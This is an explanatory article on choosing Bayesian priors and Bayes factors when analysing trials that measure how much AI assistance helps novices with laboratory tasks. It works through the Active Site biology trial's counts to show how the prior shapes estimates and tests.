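# Choosing Bayesian priors when estimating how much AI assistance helps misuse

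## Uplift trials, Bayesian estimates and the role of a prior

An uplift trial is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI system changes what people can do. Researchers give one group an AI system and a similar group only the tools they would otherwise have, usually the internet. The difference in how the groups perform on the same task is the *uplift*. In trials about misuse, the task is a safe substitute for a skill someone would need to cause harm, such as a laboratory technique. These trials are slow and expensive, so they tend to be small, and often only a handful of participants succeed. The results alone are then consistent with a wide range of effect sizes. A Bayesian analysis combines the results with a *prior*, a probability distribution over effect sizes that the analyst chooses without using the trial's results. When few participants succeed, the prior can affect the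 estimate more than the trial results do.

### Why developers and governments run uplift trials

Until recently, an AI company could cite its model scoring below human experts on a biology benchmark as some evidence that the model would not help anyone do much harm. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has published an account of how this argument stopped working, written by a co-author of one large trial. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities. That score removed a reason for reassurance but didn't show that the model would help people do harm, because a model can answer an expert's question well and still be of little use to a novice who doesn't know what to ask. Finding out whether it helps novices requires observing them as they try to use it.

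Regulation is another reason to run uplift trials. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the EU AI Act mandates evaluations of the most capable models, that New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 require public reporting of safety evaluations, and that developers have voluntarily tied decisions to risk thresholds. If a threshold concerns how much a model *helps* people, testing the model alone cannot show whether it has crossed that threshold.

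Developers also run their own small trials before a release. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one in which the developer Reflection compared novices who had its new Beam model with novices who had Kimi K3, an existing model from another company. The question was how much releasing Beam would add to the risk, so an internet-only group would have been the wrong comparison. Uplift is always measured relative to a control group, so two trials with different control groups estimate different quantities, even if both results are called uplift.

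Red-teamers try to get a model to produce harmful output. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, object that these exercises end as soon as the harmful content appears, and that the reports rarely include a baseline for what motivated people could have done with a search engine. A red-team exercise can therefore show that a model is capable of producing harmful content, but it usually gives no estimate of how much difference the model makes.

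Nobody can attempt a task for the first time both with and without AI, so in a randomised trial researchers assign people by chance to work with or without it, then compare the groups. On average, random assignment makes the groups alike in patience, dexterity, prior knowledge and every other trait, including those nobody thought to measure. If the groups' results then differ by more than chance would readily produce, access to the AI system is the likely cause.

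The labels do not always match this distinction. A table of past studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) includes a randomised red-team study by the research organisation RAND, with 15 small teams. A reviewer should check for random assignment and a control arm rather than rely on the name.

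### The Active Site trial

The numbers used from here on come from the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The research group Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025, and it cost $1.9 million, according to METR. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues reported the results in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

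The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory techniques. Everyone received four hours of training in how to use AI models before an independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to the AI arm and 76 to the control arm. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks: micropipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, production of a harmless virus, and RNA quantification. They received goals but no protocols, and could try each task as often as they liked. The control arm could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The AI arm could also use the current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The staff who judged the samples did not know which arm each came from.

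The preregistered main outcome was completing all three tasks in the *core workflow* (cell culture, cloning and virus production). Four people in the AI arm and five in the control arm completed them.

| Outcome | With AI (of 77) | Without AI (of 76) | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core workflow | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) | 0.79 |
| Micropipetting | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) | 1.05 |
| Cell culture | 53 (68.8%) | 42 (55.3%) | 1.25 |
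| Molecular cloning | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) | 0.85 |
| Virus production | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) | 1.54 |
| RNA quantification | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) | 1.58 |

(The counts for the individual tasks follow by arithmetic from the rates, differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues published.)

None of these differences is statistically significant at the 5% level. Cell culture comes closest, with a one-sided P value of 0.059. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the cell-culture gap is wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. But the arm a person was assigned to might have affected their attendance, so the calculations below use the safer comparison of all 153 participants.

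The AI models in the trial are old, and models have advanced greatly since. METR calls the result a snapshot of mid-2025 and notes that four new frontier models launched while the trial was running. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had made consequential mistakes, some in planning steps that need no manual skill. Models from 2026 no longer make those mistakes, so the same trial run today could well find more uplift. Hong and colleagues also caution against using their result to estimate worst-case risk. This section uses the trial to illustrate a method, not to estimate the present risk.

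### A planning assumption that failed

To decide before the trial how many people to recruit, the researchers simulated the core workflow and assumed that 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the AI arm would complete it. If so, about 75 people per arm would give the trial 90% *power*, meaning a 90% chance of a statistically significant result if the assumed effect was real.

The success rates assumed in the simulation imply about 31 completions among the 77 participants with AI and 14 among the 76 without, but the trial had only nine in total. Specialists and forecasters surveyed beforehand had also expected more. In the control arm, the simulation assumed that 53% would succeed at cell culture, close to the actual 55.3%, so the shortfall came from the other tasks. It assumed 58.5% would succeed at cloning and 42% at virus production, while the actual figures were 18% and 12%.

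Hong and colleagues calculate that, given how rarely the control arm succeeded, the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling. Its finding of no significant difference therefore does not show that AI had no effect, because the trial would more likely than not have found the same even if AI had doubled the novices' odds.

The Active Site trial was limited by its small number of successes. With 153 participants, it was not small for this field. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants, and earlier wet-lab studies had ten or fewer.

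### Risk ratios, odds ratios and standard errors

The *risk ratio* is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it, so a value of 1 means no uplift. It is 5.2% / 6.6% ≈ 0.79 for the core workflow and 68.8% / 55.3% ≈ 1.25 for cell culture. Vaccaro and colleagues propose essentially this quantity as the main measure of harmful uplift, and they treat an infinite ratio, where users succeed only with AI, as a flag for a new capability. In a small trial, however, an infinite ratio can arise by chance. If novices complete a task 6.6% of the time without AI, a control arm of ten people will have no successes about half the time, and the ratio will then be infinite if anyone in the AI arm succeeds.

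The *odds* of success are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, and the *odds ratio* divides the odds with AI by the odds without:

- Core workflow: (4/73) / (5/71) ≈ 0.78
- Cell culture: (53/24) / (42/34) ≈ 1.79

The odds ratio and the risk ratio are nearly equal when success is rare (0.78 and 0.79 for the core workflow) but diverge when it is common. For cell culture, the odds ratio of 1.79 makes the effect look much larger than the risk ratio of 1.25 does, though both describe the same 153 people. Anyone who reads "1.8-fold" in a summary should check which ratio it is.

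Analysts mostly work with the natural logarithm of the odds ratio, called the *log odds ratio*. On this scale, zero means no uplift, doubling the odds (+0.69) and halving them (−0.69) are equally far from zero, and the estimate's sampling distribution is closer to normal. The log odds ratio is ln 0.778 ≈ −0.25 for the core workflow and ln 1.788 ≈ 0.58 for cell culture.

A repeat of the trial with 153 different novices would give somewhat different numbers. The *standard error* estimates how much the result would typically vary between such repeats. For a log odds ratio there is a simple approximate formula, the square root of the sum of the reciprocals of the four counts:

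- Core workflow: √(1/4 + 1/73 + 1/5 + 1/71) ≈ 0.691
- Cell culture: √(1/53 + 1/24 + 1/42 + 1/34) ≈ 0.337

In short, the trial gives **−0.25 (standard error 0.69)** for the core workflow and **0.58 (standard error 0.34)** for cell culture.

The core-workflow sum repays a closer look. The nine successes contribute 1/4 + 1/5 = 0.45 out of a total of 0.478, or 94% of it, and the 144 failures contribute the rest. Suppose the researchers had recruited another 144 people and every one of them had failed. The standard error would have dropped from 0.691 to 0.681, which is almost nothing for a doubling of the budget. Had the planned success rates held, on the other hand, the same 153 people would have given a standard error of about 0.37. (The formula is only an approximation, and with four successes a rough one. With zero successes in an arm it fails outright, since it then contains 1/0, and the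 analyst has to work with the exact binomial probabilities.)

For the core workflow, the approximate 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate) runs from −1.61 to 1.10, or 0.20 to 3.0 as an odds ratio. The effect the researchers designed the trial to detect corresponds to an odds ratio of 2.9. The trial therefore did not rule out either that large uplift or the possibility that AI cut the odds to a fifth.

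### Likelihood, prior and posterior

The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed data as a function of the effect size. A higher likelihood means that an effect size accounts better for the counts. In the normal approximation, the core-workflow result is about 2.4 times as probable if AI has no effect as if it doubles the odds. But the cell-culture result is about 4 times as probable if AI doubles the odds as if it has no effect.

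Calculating how probable each effect size is requires a prior as well as a likelihood. Bayes' theorem multiplies the two at every effect size and rescales the results so that the total probability is 1. This gives the *posterior*, the distribution that the prior and data together support. A 95% *credible interval* is a range that contains 95% of the posterior probability. We can therefore say that the effect lies in this range with 95% probability, which is how people often misread a confidence interval, but this statement is only as reliable as the prior and the model of the data.

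If the prior is a normal distribution and the estimate is approximately normal too, the posterior is also normal and the calculation fits on one line. Define the *precision* of a distribution as 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation (or of its standard error, for an estimate). Let the prior have mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, and let the trial give the estimate *d* with standard error *e*. Then:

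posterior mean = (*m*/*s*² + *d*/*e*²) / (1/*s*² + 1/*e*²)

posterior standard deviation = 1 / √(1/*s*² + 1/*e*²)

The posterior mean is an average of the prior mean and the trial's estimate, each weighted by its precision. The precisions simply add, so the posterior is always narrower than either ingredient. (This is convenient and not always comforting. It remains true when the prior and the data flatly disagree.)

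### Why the prior matters more when successes are few

A normal prior on the log odds ratio with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, chosen only for illustration, puts 95% of its probability on odds ratios between about 0.38 and 2.7. Its precision is 1/0.5² = 4, compared with 1/0.691² ≈ 2.1 for the core-workflow estimate and 1/0.337² ≈ 8.8 for the cell-culture estimate. The prior therefore gets 4/(4 + 2.1), or about 66%, of the weight for the core workflow and 4/(4 + 8.8), or about 31%, for cell culture.

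| | Core workflow | Cell culture |
|---|---|---|
| Trial's log odds ratio (standard error) | −0.25 (0.69) | 0.58 (0.34) |
| Weight of the prior | 66% | 31% |
| Posterior mean (standard deviation) | −0.09 (0.41) | 0.40 (0.28) |
| As an odds ratio, with 95% credible interval | 0.92 (0.41 to 2.03) | 1.49 (0.86 to 2.58) |

The two columns have the same prior, participants and eight-week period, and differ only in the number of successes. That difference is enough to change whether the prior or the data has more weight in the estimate. At the success rates the researchers had planned for, the prior's weight in the core-workflow estimate would have been about 36%. Because those rates did not hold, its weight was nearly twice that.

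At the observed success rates, a prior with a standard deviation of 0.5 (a precision of 4) provides as much information about the core workflow as a further trial of roughly 290 novices. For cell culture, the same prior is equivalent to only about 70 novices. An analyst who uses this prior is in effect claiming to have that much information already. Whether the claim is reasonable depends on where the 0.5 came from, which the updating formula does not check.

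The centre of the prior matters just as much. Suppose a second analyst, impressed by benchmark scores, keeps the standard deviation at 0.5 but centres the prior on a doubling of the odds (a mean of 0.69). The posterior odds ratio for cell culture rises from 1.49 to 1.85, so both analysts would report that AI probably helped but disagree about how much. The ratio for the core workflow rises from 0.92 to 1.45, so from the same nine successes one analyst would estimate that AI slightly hindered the novices and the other that it raised their odds of success by nearly half.

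## Choosing what the prior is for: measuring an effect or testing a theory

The two analysts who drew different estimates from the same nine completions were both asking how large the uplift is. Someone else might want to use the trial to compare two theories. Suppose a biosecurity specialist holds that novices fail in the laboratory mainly because they lack good advice, so access to a capable AI model should raise their success rate considerably. A sceptic holds that success depends entirely on manual skill and that AI access makes no difference. The question is then which claim the results favour, and by how much.

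The same trial can be used to measure an effect and to test a theory, but each use needs its own prior. A prior that is harmless for measuring the effect can badly distort a test of the theory.

### The prior for each question

An *estimation prior* is used to estimate how large an effect is. The analyst wants a posterior close to the true effect, so the prior should cover every effect size that might be true, including those where AI hinders people, roughly in proportion to how plausible each one is. Hong and colleagues ran a Bayesian analysis of this kind after the trial. They pooled the five tasks in one model with *weakly informative* priors, which allow for plausible effects but are narrow enough to rule out absurd ones. They estimated that AI access multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this sort by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability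 that the multiplier is above 1.

A *theory-derived prior* is used to test a theory. It states which effect sizes the theory predicts and how strongly. The analyst's own opinion of the theory should not affect it. A sceptic testing the specialist's claim has to represent the specialist's predictions fairly, which means including large effects that the sceptic thinks are fanciful and excluding negative effects, because the theory doesn't predict them.

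The 85.5% is the probability that AI helped rather than hindered, assuming it did one or the other. It cannot test the theory that AI had no effect, because a continuous prior gives any single value, including zero, a probability of zero, and no amount of data can raise it. To test "no uplift", an analyst has to include it as a separate hypothesis.

### What a Bayes factor measures

The *Bayes factor* is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. Harold Jeffreys, a Cambridge geophysicist and statistician, worked it out in the 1930s, and Alan Turing arrived at it independently while breaking German codes.

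*A Review of Applications of the Bayes Factor in Psychological Research* (Heck, Boehm and colleagues, 2023) explains the calculation with an imaginary test of extrasensory perception. Forty people each guess which of two cards hides a picture, and 26 guess right. If everyone is guessing at random, the probability of exactly 26 correct answers is about 2.1%. Someone who believes in a weak psychic ability might predict a success rate between 50% and 60%, with all values in that range equally likely. Averaged over that range, the probability of 26 correct answers is about 6%, so the Bayes factor is 2.83 in favour of the ability. Another believer might treat every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. All 41 possible scores then have the same probability, about 2.4%, and the Bayes factor drops to 1.16 on the same data because the prediction was less specific.

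(Statisticians say that a hypothesis "predicts" data when it gives them a high probability, whether or not anyone made a forecast.)

The odds a reader should give two hypotheses after seeing the data are the odds they gave beforehand multiplied by the Bayes factor. If the factor is 2.2 in favour of no uplift, a reader who started at even odds should now put the probability of no uplift at 69%, while a reader who started at four to one in favour of the uplift theory should still favour it, at about 1.8 to one. Both can accept the factor of 2.2 even though they disagree about the conclusion. Zoltan Dienes, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, points out in *Using Bayes to get the most out of non-significant results* (2014) that "prior" can mean either the odds between the theories or the predictions that each theory makes. He leaves the odds to the reader and concentrates on the predictions,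 and from here on "prior" means the predictions.

Jeffreys suggested treating a Bayes factor above 3 as substantial evidence for a hypothesis, a factor below 1/3 as substantial evidence against it, and anything in between as weak evidence. According to Dienes, a result that just reaches statistical significance usually gives a factor of about 3 when the effect is about as large as expected. These thresholds are conventions on a continuous scale, and some researchers prefer to wait for a factor of 6 or 10.

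### The formula for a half-normal alternative

To test the specialist's theory against the sceptic's, the analyst needs a distribution for each. The sceptic's is a *point null*, with all the probability on a log odds ratio of exactly zero. For the specialist's, Dienes recommends a *half-normal* distribution, which is a normal distribution centred on zero with its negative half removed and its positive half doubled in height. Its scale *s* is the effect expected under the theory. Small effects are then more probable than large ones, and effects beyond about twice the scale are improbable. The two hypotheses are hard to tell apart because the half-normal is highest near zero, the null value. Dienes counts this as a merit because a clear result despite this difficulty is more convincing.

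Removing the negative half of the prior matters because the theory predicts a direction. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, a psychologist at the University of Amsterdam, argues on the blog Bayesian Spectacles that a symmetrical prior misrepresents such a theory, since it puts half its probability on effects the theory rules out.

Let the trial's estimate be *d* with standard error *e*, and let *z* = *d*/*e*, the number of standard errors between the estimate and zero. Let *k* = *s*²/(*s*² + *e*²). By the precision formula already given, *k* is the weight on the trial's estimate when the prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation *s*.

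1. Under the null, *d* has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation *e*.
2. Under the alternative, the probability of *d* is the average of its likelihood over the half-normal prior.
3. For a full normal prior, Bayes' theorem splits the product of likelihood and prior into two parts. One is the overall density of *d*, which is normal with mean 0 and variance *s*² + *e*². The other is the posterior for the effect, which is normal with mean *kd* and standard deviation *e*√*k*.
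4. The half-normal prior keeps only positive effects and doubles their density. The average is therefore twice the overall density of *d*, multiplied by the share of the posterior that lies above zero. That share is Φ(*z*√*k*), where Φ(*x*) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below *x*.
5. Dividing by the density of *d* under the null gives the Bayes factor in favour of uplift:

*B* = 2Φ(*z*√*k*) × √(1 − *k*) × exp(*kz*²/2)

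The direction term, 2Φ(*z*√*k*), runs from 0 to 2. It is near 2 when the data strongly favour uplift, 1 when they favour neither direction, and near 0 when they strongly favour hindrance. Wagenmakers quotes Jeffreys describing these three cases. The fit term, exp(*kz*²/2), grows as the estimate moves away from zero, because the null fits it less well. The spread term, √(1 − *k*), is always below 1 and shrinks as the prior gets wider.

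For the core workflow, *z* = −0.25/0.69 ≈ −0.36. With a scale of 1, *k* ≈ 0.68, and the three terms are 0.77, 0.57 and 1.05. Their product is about 0.45, so the data are less than half as probable under this version of the uplift theory as under no uplift. The Bayes factor for no uplift is about 2.2.

### The Active Site trial with two scales

A scale of 1 is close to what people actually expected of the core workflow. The completion rates in the researchers' planning simulation amount to a log odds ratio of 1.07. Hong and colleagues also report what the surveyed specialists and forecasters predicted: 12% of novices completing the workflow without AI and 27% with it, which comes to 1.00. (Getting a scale from a threat model takes more work, and has its own section further on.)

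A scale of 5 is not derived from any theory. Analysts choose a number like this to avoid committing to anything. The table compares the two scales. The estimation rows use a full normal prior centred on zero, and the Bayes factors use the half-normal with the same scale.

| | Core workflow, scale 1 | Core workflow, scale 5 | Cell culture, scale 1 | Cell culture, scale 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated odds ratio | 0.84 | 0.78 | 1.68 | 1.78 |
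| 95% credible interval | 0.28 to 2.6 | 0.20 to 3.0 | 0.90 to 3.2 | 0.92 to 3.4 |
| Probability that AI helped | 38% | 36% | 95% | 96% |
| Bayes factor for uplift | 0.45 | 0.11 | 2.3 | 0.56 |
| Bayes factor for no uplift | 2.2 | 9.5 | 0.44 | 1.8 |

The choice of prior matters little when the goal is only to estimate the size of the effect. Changing it makes the core-workflow interval somewhat wider, barely changes the cell-culture interval, and would not alter any decision.

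The Bayes factors change more than fourfold. For the core workflow, the evidence for no uplift goes from too weak to mention to a Bayes factor of 9.5, well past Jeffreys's mark of 3. An analyst who reported only the 9.5 could claim substantial evidence that AI gave novices no help, based on four completions against five. For cell culture, the data favour uplift by 2.3 to one with a scale of 1, but favour no uplift by 1.8 to one with a scale of 5. Both figures are below 3, so a careful analyst would call the evidence weak either way, but one who reported only the favoured hypothesis would reach opposite conclusions at the two scales.

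At scale 5, the cell-culture columns show a 96% probability that AI helped and a Bayes factor that favours no uplift. Both are correct. The 96% is the probability that AI's effect on cell culture was positive, assuming it had one. The Bayes factor favours no uplift because the modest effect in the data is more probable if AI does nothing than if its effect follows a prior with a scale of 5.

For cell culture, the researchers planned for 53% success without AI and 58% with it, which is a log odds ratio of 0.20, well below a scale of 1. With 0.20 as the scale, the Bayes factor for uplift is about 2.1, so the evidence is no stronger.

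All these figures rest on the normal approximation, which is rough for the core workflow. As a check, we can take the nine completions as given and calculate directly how probable a split of four and five is at each effect size. The two factors for no uplift again come out at about 2.2 and 9.5, so the approximation does not explain the gap between them.

### The Jeffreys-Lindley paradox

The gap comes almost entirely from the spread term.

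| | Weight of the trial, *k* | Direction | Spread | Fit | Bayes factor for uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core workflow, scale 1 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 1.05 | 0.45 |
| Core workflow, scale 5 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 1.07 | 0.11 |
| Cell culture, scale 1 | 0.90 | 1.90 | 0.32 | 3.79 | 2.3 |
| Cell culture, scale 5 | 0.995 | 1.91 | 0.067 | 4.38 | 0.56 |

A half-normal with a scale of 5 puts half its probability on odds ratios above 29. Multiplying the control arm's odds of completing the core workflow by 29 would give a completion rate of about 67%, or about 52 of the 77 people in the AI arm. Under this version of the uplift theory, there was an even chance that more than 52 people would finish, but four did. More than a third of the probability is on odds ratios above 100, which would mean at least 67 people finishing. Because probabilities must add up to 1, the probability assigned to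 results like 52 or 67 completions is not available for results like the one that occurred. In *Bayesian Inference and Testing Any Hypothesis You Can Specify*, Etz, Haaf and colleagues (2018) describe a vague hypothesis as one that covers so many outcomes that it predicts none of them strongly.

Widening the prior makes this worse without limit. Once the scale is much larger than the standard error, doubling it roughly halves the Bayes factor for uplift. At a scale of 50, the core workflow gives about 95 to one for no uplift, while the credible interval is almost exactly the same as at a scale of 5. The two analyses diverge because *k* approaches 1 as the scale grows. In estimation, this gives the trial nearly all the weight, which is what someone who picks a vague prior wants. The Bayes factor for uplift, however, contains √(1 − *k*), which drives it towards zero.

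Statisticians call this the *Jeffreys-Lindley paradox*, after Jeffreys and Dennis Lindley, whose paper on it appeared in 1957. They usually describe it in terms of the size of the study rather than the width of the prior. Suppose the half-normal prior has a scale of 1 and the estimate is 1.96 standard errors above zero, which is just significant at the 5% level. If the standard error is 0.34, as for cell culture, the Bayes factor is about 3.5 in favour of uplift. A trial with 100 times as many people would have a standard error a tenth as large. If its estimate were also 1.96 standard errors above zero, the estimated odds ratio would be only 1.07, and the Bayes factor would be 2.2 in favour of *no* uplift. A significance test treats the two results as equally strong, but the Bayes factor changes direction because an odds ratio of 1.07 is a poor match for a theory that predicts something like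 2 or 3. The spread term depends only on the ratio of *s* to *e*, so widening the prior and shrinking the standard error have the same effect on it.

Whether this is a defect depends on what the wide prior is meant to represent. If someone actually holds a theory that allows effects of any size, that theory deserves little credit when a small effect turns up. *Four reasons to prefer Bayesian analyses over significance testing* (Dienes and Mclatchie, 2017) compares two forecasts of an earthquake in Tokyo. The first is for Tuesday between 2 and 4 pm, with a magnitude between 5 and 6. The second covers any time from Monday to Saturday and any magnitude from imperceptible to intense. A magnitude 5.1 earthquake on Tuesday at 2:30 pm would fit both forecasts, but people would be more impressed by the first forecaster.

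They also give an example in log odds ratios. In a small study, 75% of people who had held a cold pack chose a treat for themselves over one for a friend, against 46% of those who had held a hot pack, a log odds ratio of 1.26. Imagine a much larger replication that finds 0.28 with a standard error of 0.14, which is statistically significant. Against a half-normal with a scale of 1.26, the Bayes factor is only 1.56. Had the first study found 0.40, the same replication would have given 3.81. (The formula above reproduces both values.)

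But most analysts who pick a scale of 5 hold no such theory. They chose it to leave the answer to the data, and for estimation it more or less does that. In a Bayes factor, though, the same prior stands for extreme predictions that the specialist never made, and their failure counts against the specialist. This should worry anyone reviewing a safety case, because a developer who would like to report that its model gives no uplift can strengthen the apparent evidence just by widening the prior, and the choice will look like modesty. If a report gives a Bayes factor against uplift, a reviewer should work out the median odds ratio that the prior predicts (for a half-normal, the exponential of 0.67 times the scale) and ask whether anyone has claimed an effect that large.

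### The case for Bayes factors

Dienes mainly argues that researchers need to distinguish evidence *for* no effect from an absence of evidence, and that significance tests cannot do this because a large P value is compatible with either. Statistical power cannot do it either, because it describes how a study would perform over many repetitions and takes no account of the result obtained. Dienes and Mclatchie found studies in a single journal issue of replications where power was a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. One had more than 90% power to detect the original effect and found nothing significant, but its estimate fell about halfway between zero and the original result, and the Bayes factor was 0.97, which is almost no evidence either way. Another had only 24% power, but its result went far enough in the wrong direction to give a Bayes factor of 0.31, just past the threshold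 for substantial evidence against the theory.

The Active Site trial shows why this is useful. Its low power is a reason not to read much into the lack of significance. The Bayes factor, calculated with a scale that people had actually predicted, also measures how strongly the result favours no uplift. At 2.2, it favours no uplift slightly, but not enough to settle the question.

Intervals can also support a claim of no effect, but only if someone first specifies the smallest effect that matters. Dienes thinks this minimum is often the hardest thing to derive from a theory, and that a typical or maximum effect is easier. He imagines a study of whether people get better at shooting footballs by picturing themselves doing it. Real practice adds 12 goals per 100 kicks, which is a sensible maximum for imagined practice. Imagined practice adds 0.4, with a standard error of 1. If the smallest improvement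 that matters is half a goal, the result is inconclusive because the interval includes values above and below it. The Bayes factor is 0.11 with that minimum and 0.15 with a minimum of zero, so it favours no effect in both cases and the choice of minimum makes little difference.

### The case for estimation only

John Kruschke, a psychologist and author of widely used textbooks on Bayesian analysis, objects that a Bayes factor is too sensitive to how the analyst specifies the alternative to deserve much trust. The two-scale comparison supports his objection. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, has long made a related complaint. He also argues that hardly any effect in research on people is exactly zero, so nobody should care about testing zero against every other value. He would rather estimate the effect, let it vary between people and settings, and report the uncertainty.

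Defenders of Bayes factors accept that the result is sensitive to the prior but deny that this is a fault. Jeffreys called it a platitude that the answer depends on the question. Dienes and Mclatchie work through a replication of a study on hand-washing and moral judgement, where the Bayes factor is 0.09 if the alternative allows any difference the rating scale permits and 0.37 if it is scaled to the original finding. They say the two figures are answers to different questions, and only 0.37 addresses the one at issue, whether the original finding holds up. This is a good reply when there is an original finding or a theory that predicts an effect size. It is much weaker when the scale is a software default or an educated guess, because several scales are then equally defensible and the question is too vague to have one answer. The analyst can then at least calculate the factor over the whole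 range of defensible scales, a check that belongs with the reporting of results.

Extrasensory perception is the strongest counterexample to the claim that no effect is exactly zero. Etz and colleagues point out that if the ability does not exist, guesses are right exactly half the time. In the Active Site trial, by contrast, people with AI finished cell culture about six days sooner on average, ran fewer internet searches, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 monitored steps across the tasks. Some of those gaps may be chance, but it is hard to believe that eight weeks with a different source of advice would leave the odds of success exactly unchanged. On this point, Gelman is right that exact zero isn't credible as a literal claim about uplift.

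Using a null of exactly zero matters less than it might seem, because a trial of this size has too little data to distinguish zero from nearly zero. Replacing the point null with a narrow band, in which every log odds ratio from −0.1 to 0.1 is equally likely (odds ratios between 0.90 and 1.11), changes the cell-culture Bayes factor from 2.30 to 2.23 and the core-workflow factor by less than 1%. The point null here approximates "too small to notice". In a trial with thousands of successes that approximation would fail, and the analyst would have to say how small an effect is negligible. Etz and colleagues do this for a gambler with possible psychic powers. Guessing with 47% to 53% accuracy is too weak to overcome the house's edge at roulette, so that whole range can serve as the null.

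Kruschke's method also uses a band of negligible effects, but applies it to the posterior. Dienes reports that Kruschke recommends stating how far the credible interval falls inside bands of different widths, so that readers with different ideas of "negligible" can draw their own conclusions. Dienes replies that the minimum effect of interest is hard to justify. He is probably right about psychology, but in this field a safety policy or threat model is supposed to specify how much uplift would change a decision. Where it does, it supplies that minimum, which is the hard part of the estimation approach. Dienes says that intervals are the better tool when the minimum is easy to specify and the maximum is not.

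Suppose a policy treated uplift as important once AI at least doubled the odds (an arbitrary threshold, for illustration). With a normal prior of scale 1, the probability that AI at least doubled the odds is 6% for the core workflow and 30% for cell culture. With a scale of 5, the probabilities are 9% and 37%. The prior still makes a difference, but a tolerable one, and a decision-maker can use these probabilities. A Bayes factor comparing "some uplift" with "none" does not show whether the uplift reaches the threshold.

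Estimation is therefore the better default for decisions about releasing or restricting a model. A Bayes factor is worth calculating when someone has made a testable claim about the size of the effect, as the specialists and forecasters did before the Active Site trial. An analyst can do both, and Dienes and Mclatchie themselves describe testing and estimation as complementary.

The analyst cannot use one prior for both jobs. A wide estimation prior makes a poor test, as the scale of 5 showed, and a theory-derived prior makes a poor estimate. If the analyst estimates the effect on the core workflow using the half-normal of scale 1, the posterior median is an odds ratio of about 1.4, even though the AI arm completed the workflow slightly less often than the control arm. This happens because the specialist's theory rules out a negative effect, so the posterior does too.

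## Setting a prior to estimate uplift accurately

For a task that people either complete or fail, an analyst can build an estimation prior in five steps:

1. Choose a scale for the effect, usually the log odds ratio.
2. Set a prior on the *baseline rate*, the success rate people would have without AI.
3. Set a prior on the effect.
4. Simulate many trials from these priors.
5. If the simulated trials look absurd, revise the priors and simulate again.

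The log odds ratio suits step 1 because it has no upper limit. In the Active Site trial, 55.3% of the control arm completed cell culture, so no AI system could have produced a risk ratio above 1/0.553, or about 1.8. For the core workflow, which 6.6% of the control arm completed, the risk ratio could in principle reach 15. A single prior on the risk ratio therefore can't serve both tasks, but a single prior on the odds ratio can. For example, multiplying the odds by 7 raises a 6.6% success rate to 33% and a 55.3% success rate to 90%.

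### Why "flat" depends on the scale

A very wide prior on the log odds of success, such as a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, puts most of its probability on extreme success rates. Analysts often choose such a prior to avoid influencing the result, since its curve is nearly level across the middle and looks neutral. But success rates from 1% to 99% all lie between −4.6 and 4.6 on the log odds scale, and this prior spreads its probability out to about ±20. About 65% of it falls on baseline rates below 1% or above 99%, so using it means assuming that the task is probably either almost impossible or trivially easy.

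A uniform prior on the success rate itself, with every value from 0% to 100% equally likely, avoids this. On the log odds scale, it becomes a bell-shaped curve with a standard deviation of about 1.8, which is close to a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1.5. No prior is flat on both scales, so an analyst who reports a flat prior needs to say which scale it is flat on.

Giving each arm its own uniform prior causes a different problem. Irons and Cinelli (2025), in *Causally Sound Priors for Binary Experiments*, object that the two priors are independent, so learning the success rate in one arm would not change the expected rate in the other. If 1% of a population has a disease, people expect the rate among the vaccinated to be about 1% or lower, and independent priors cannot represent that expectation. In an uplift trial, two independent uniform priors imply a 50% chance that AI at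 least doubles or at least halves the success rate, and a 25% chance that the rates in the two arms differ by more than 50 percentage points.

### Setting the baseline rate

Before the Active Site trial, the surveyed specialists and forecasters expected 12% of novices to complete the core workflow without AI, which is a log odds of about −2. A normal prior on the log odds with a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1 puts 95% of its probability on baseline rates between 2% and 49%. That range is wide enough to allow for large forecasting errors, and the forecasts did turn out to be badly wrong.

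An overconfident prior on the baseline can matter a great deal, even when the question is about the effect. Suppose an analyst centered the baseline prior on the 18.8% from the researchers' planning simulation and gave it a standard deviation of only 0.25. That prior would make it nearly certain that the baseline lies between 12% and 27%. The table shows the resulting estimates for the core workflow, with the same normal prior of scale 1 on the effect in every row.

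| Prior on the control arm's success rate | Estimated odds ratio | 95% credible interval | Probability that AI helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat on the log odds | 0.84 | 0.28 to 2.6 | 38% |
| Centred on 12%, standard deviation 1 | 0.78 | 0.26 to 2.3 | 32% |
| Centred on 18.8%, standard deviation 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.16 to 1.1 | 3% |

(These figures use the normal approximation.)

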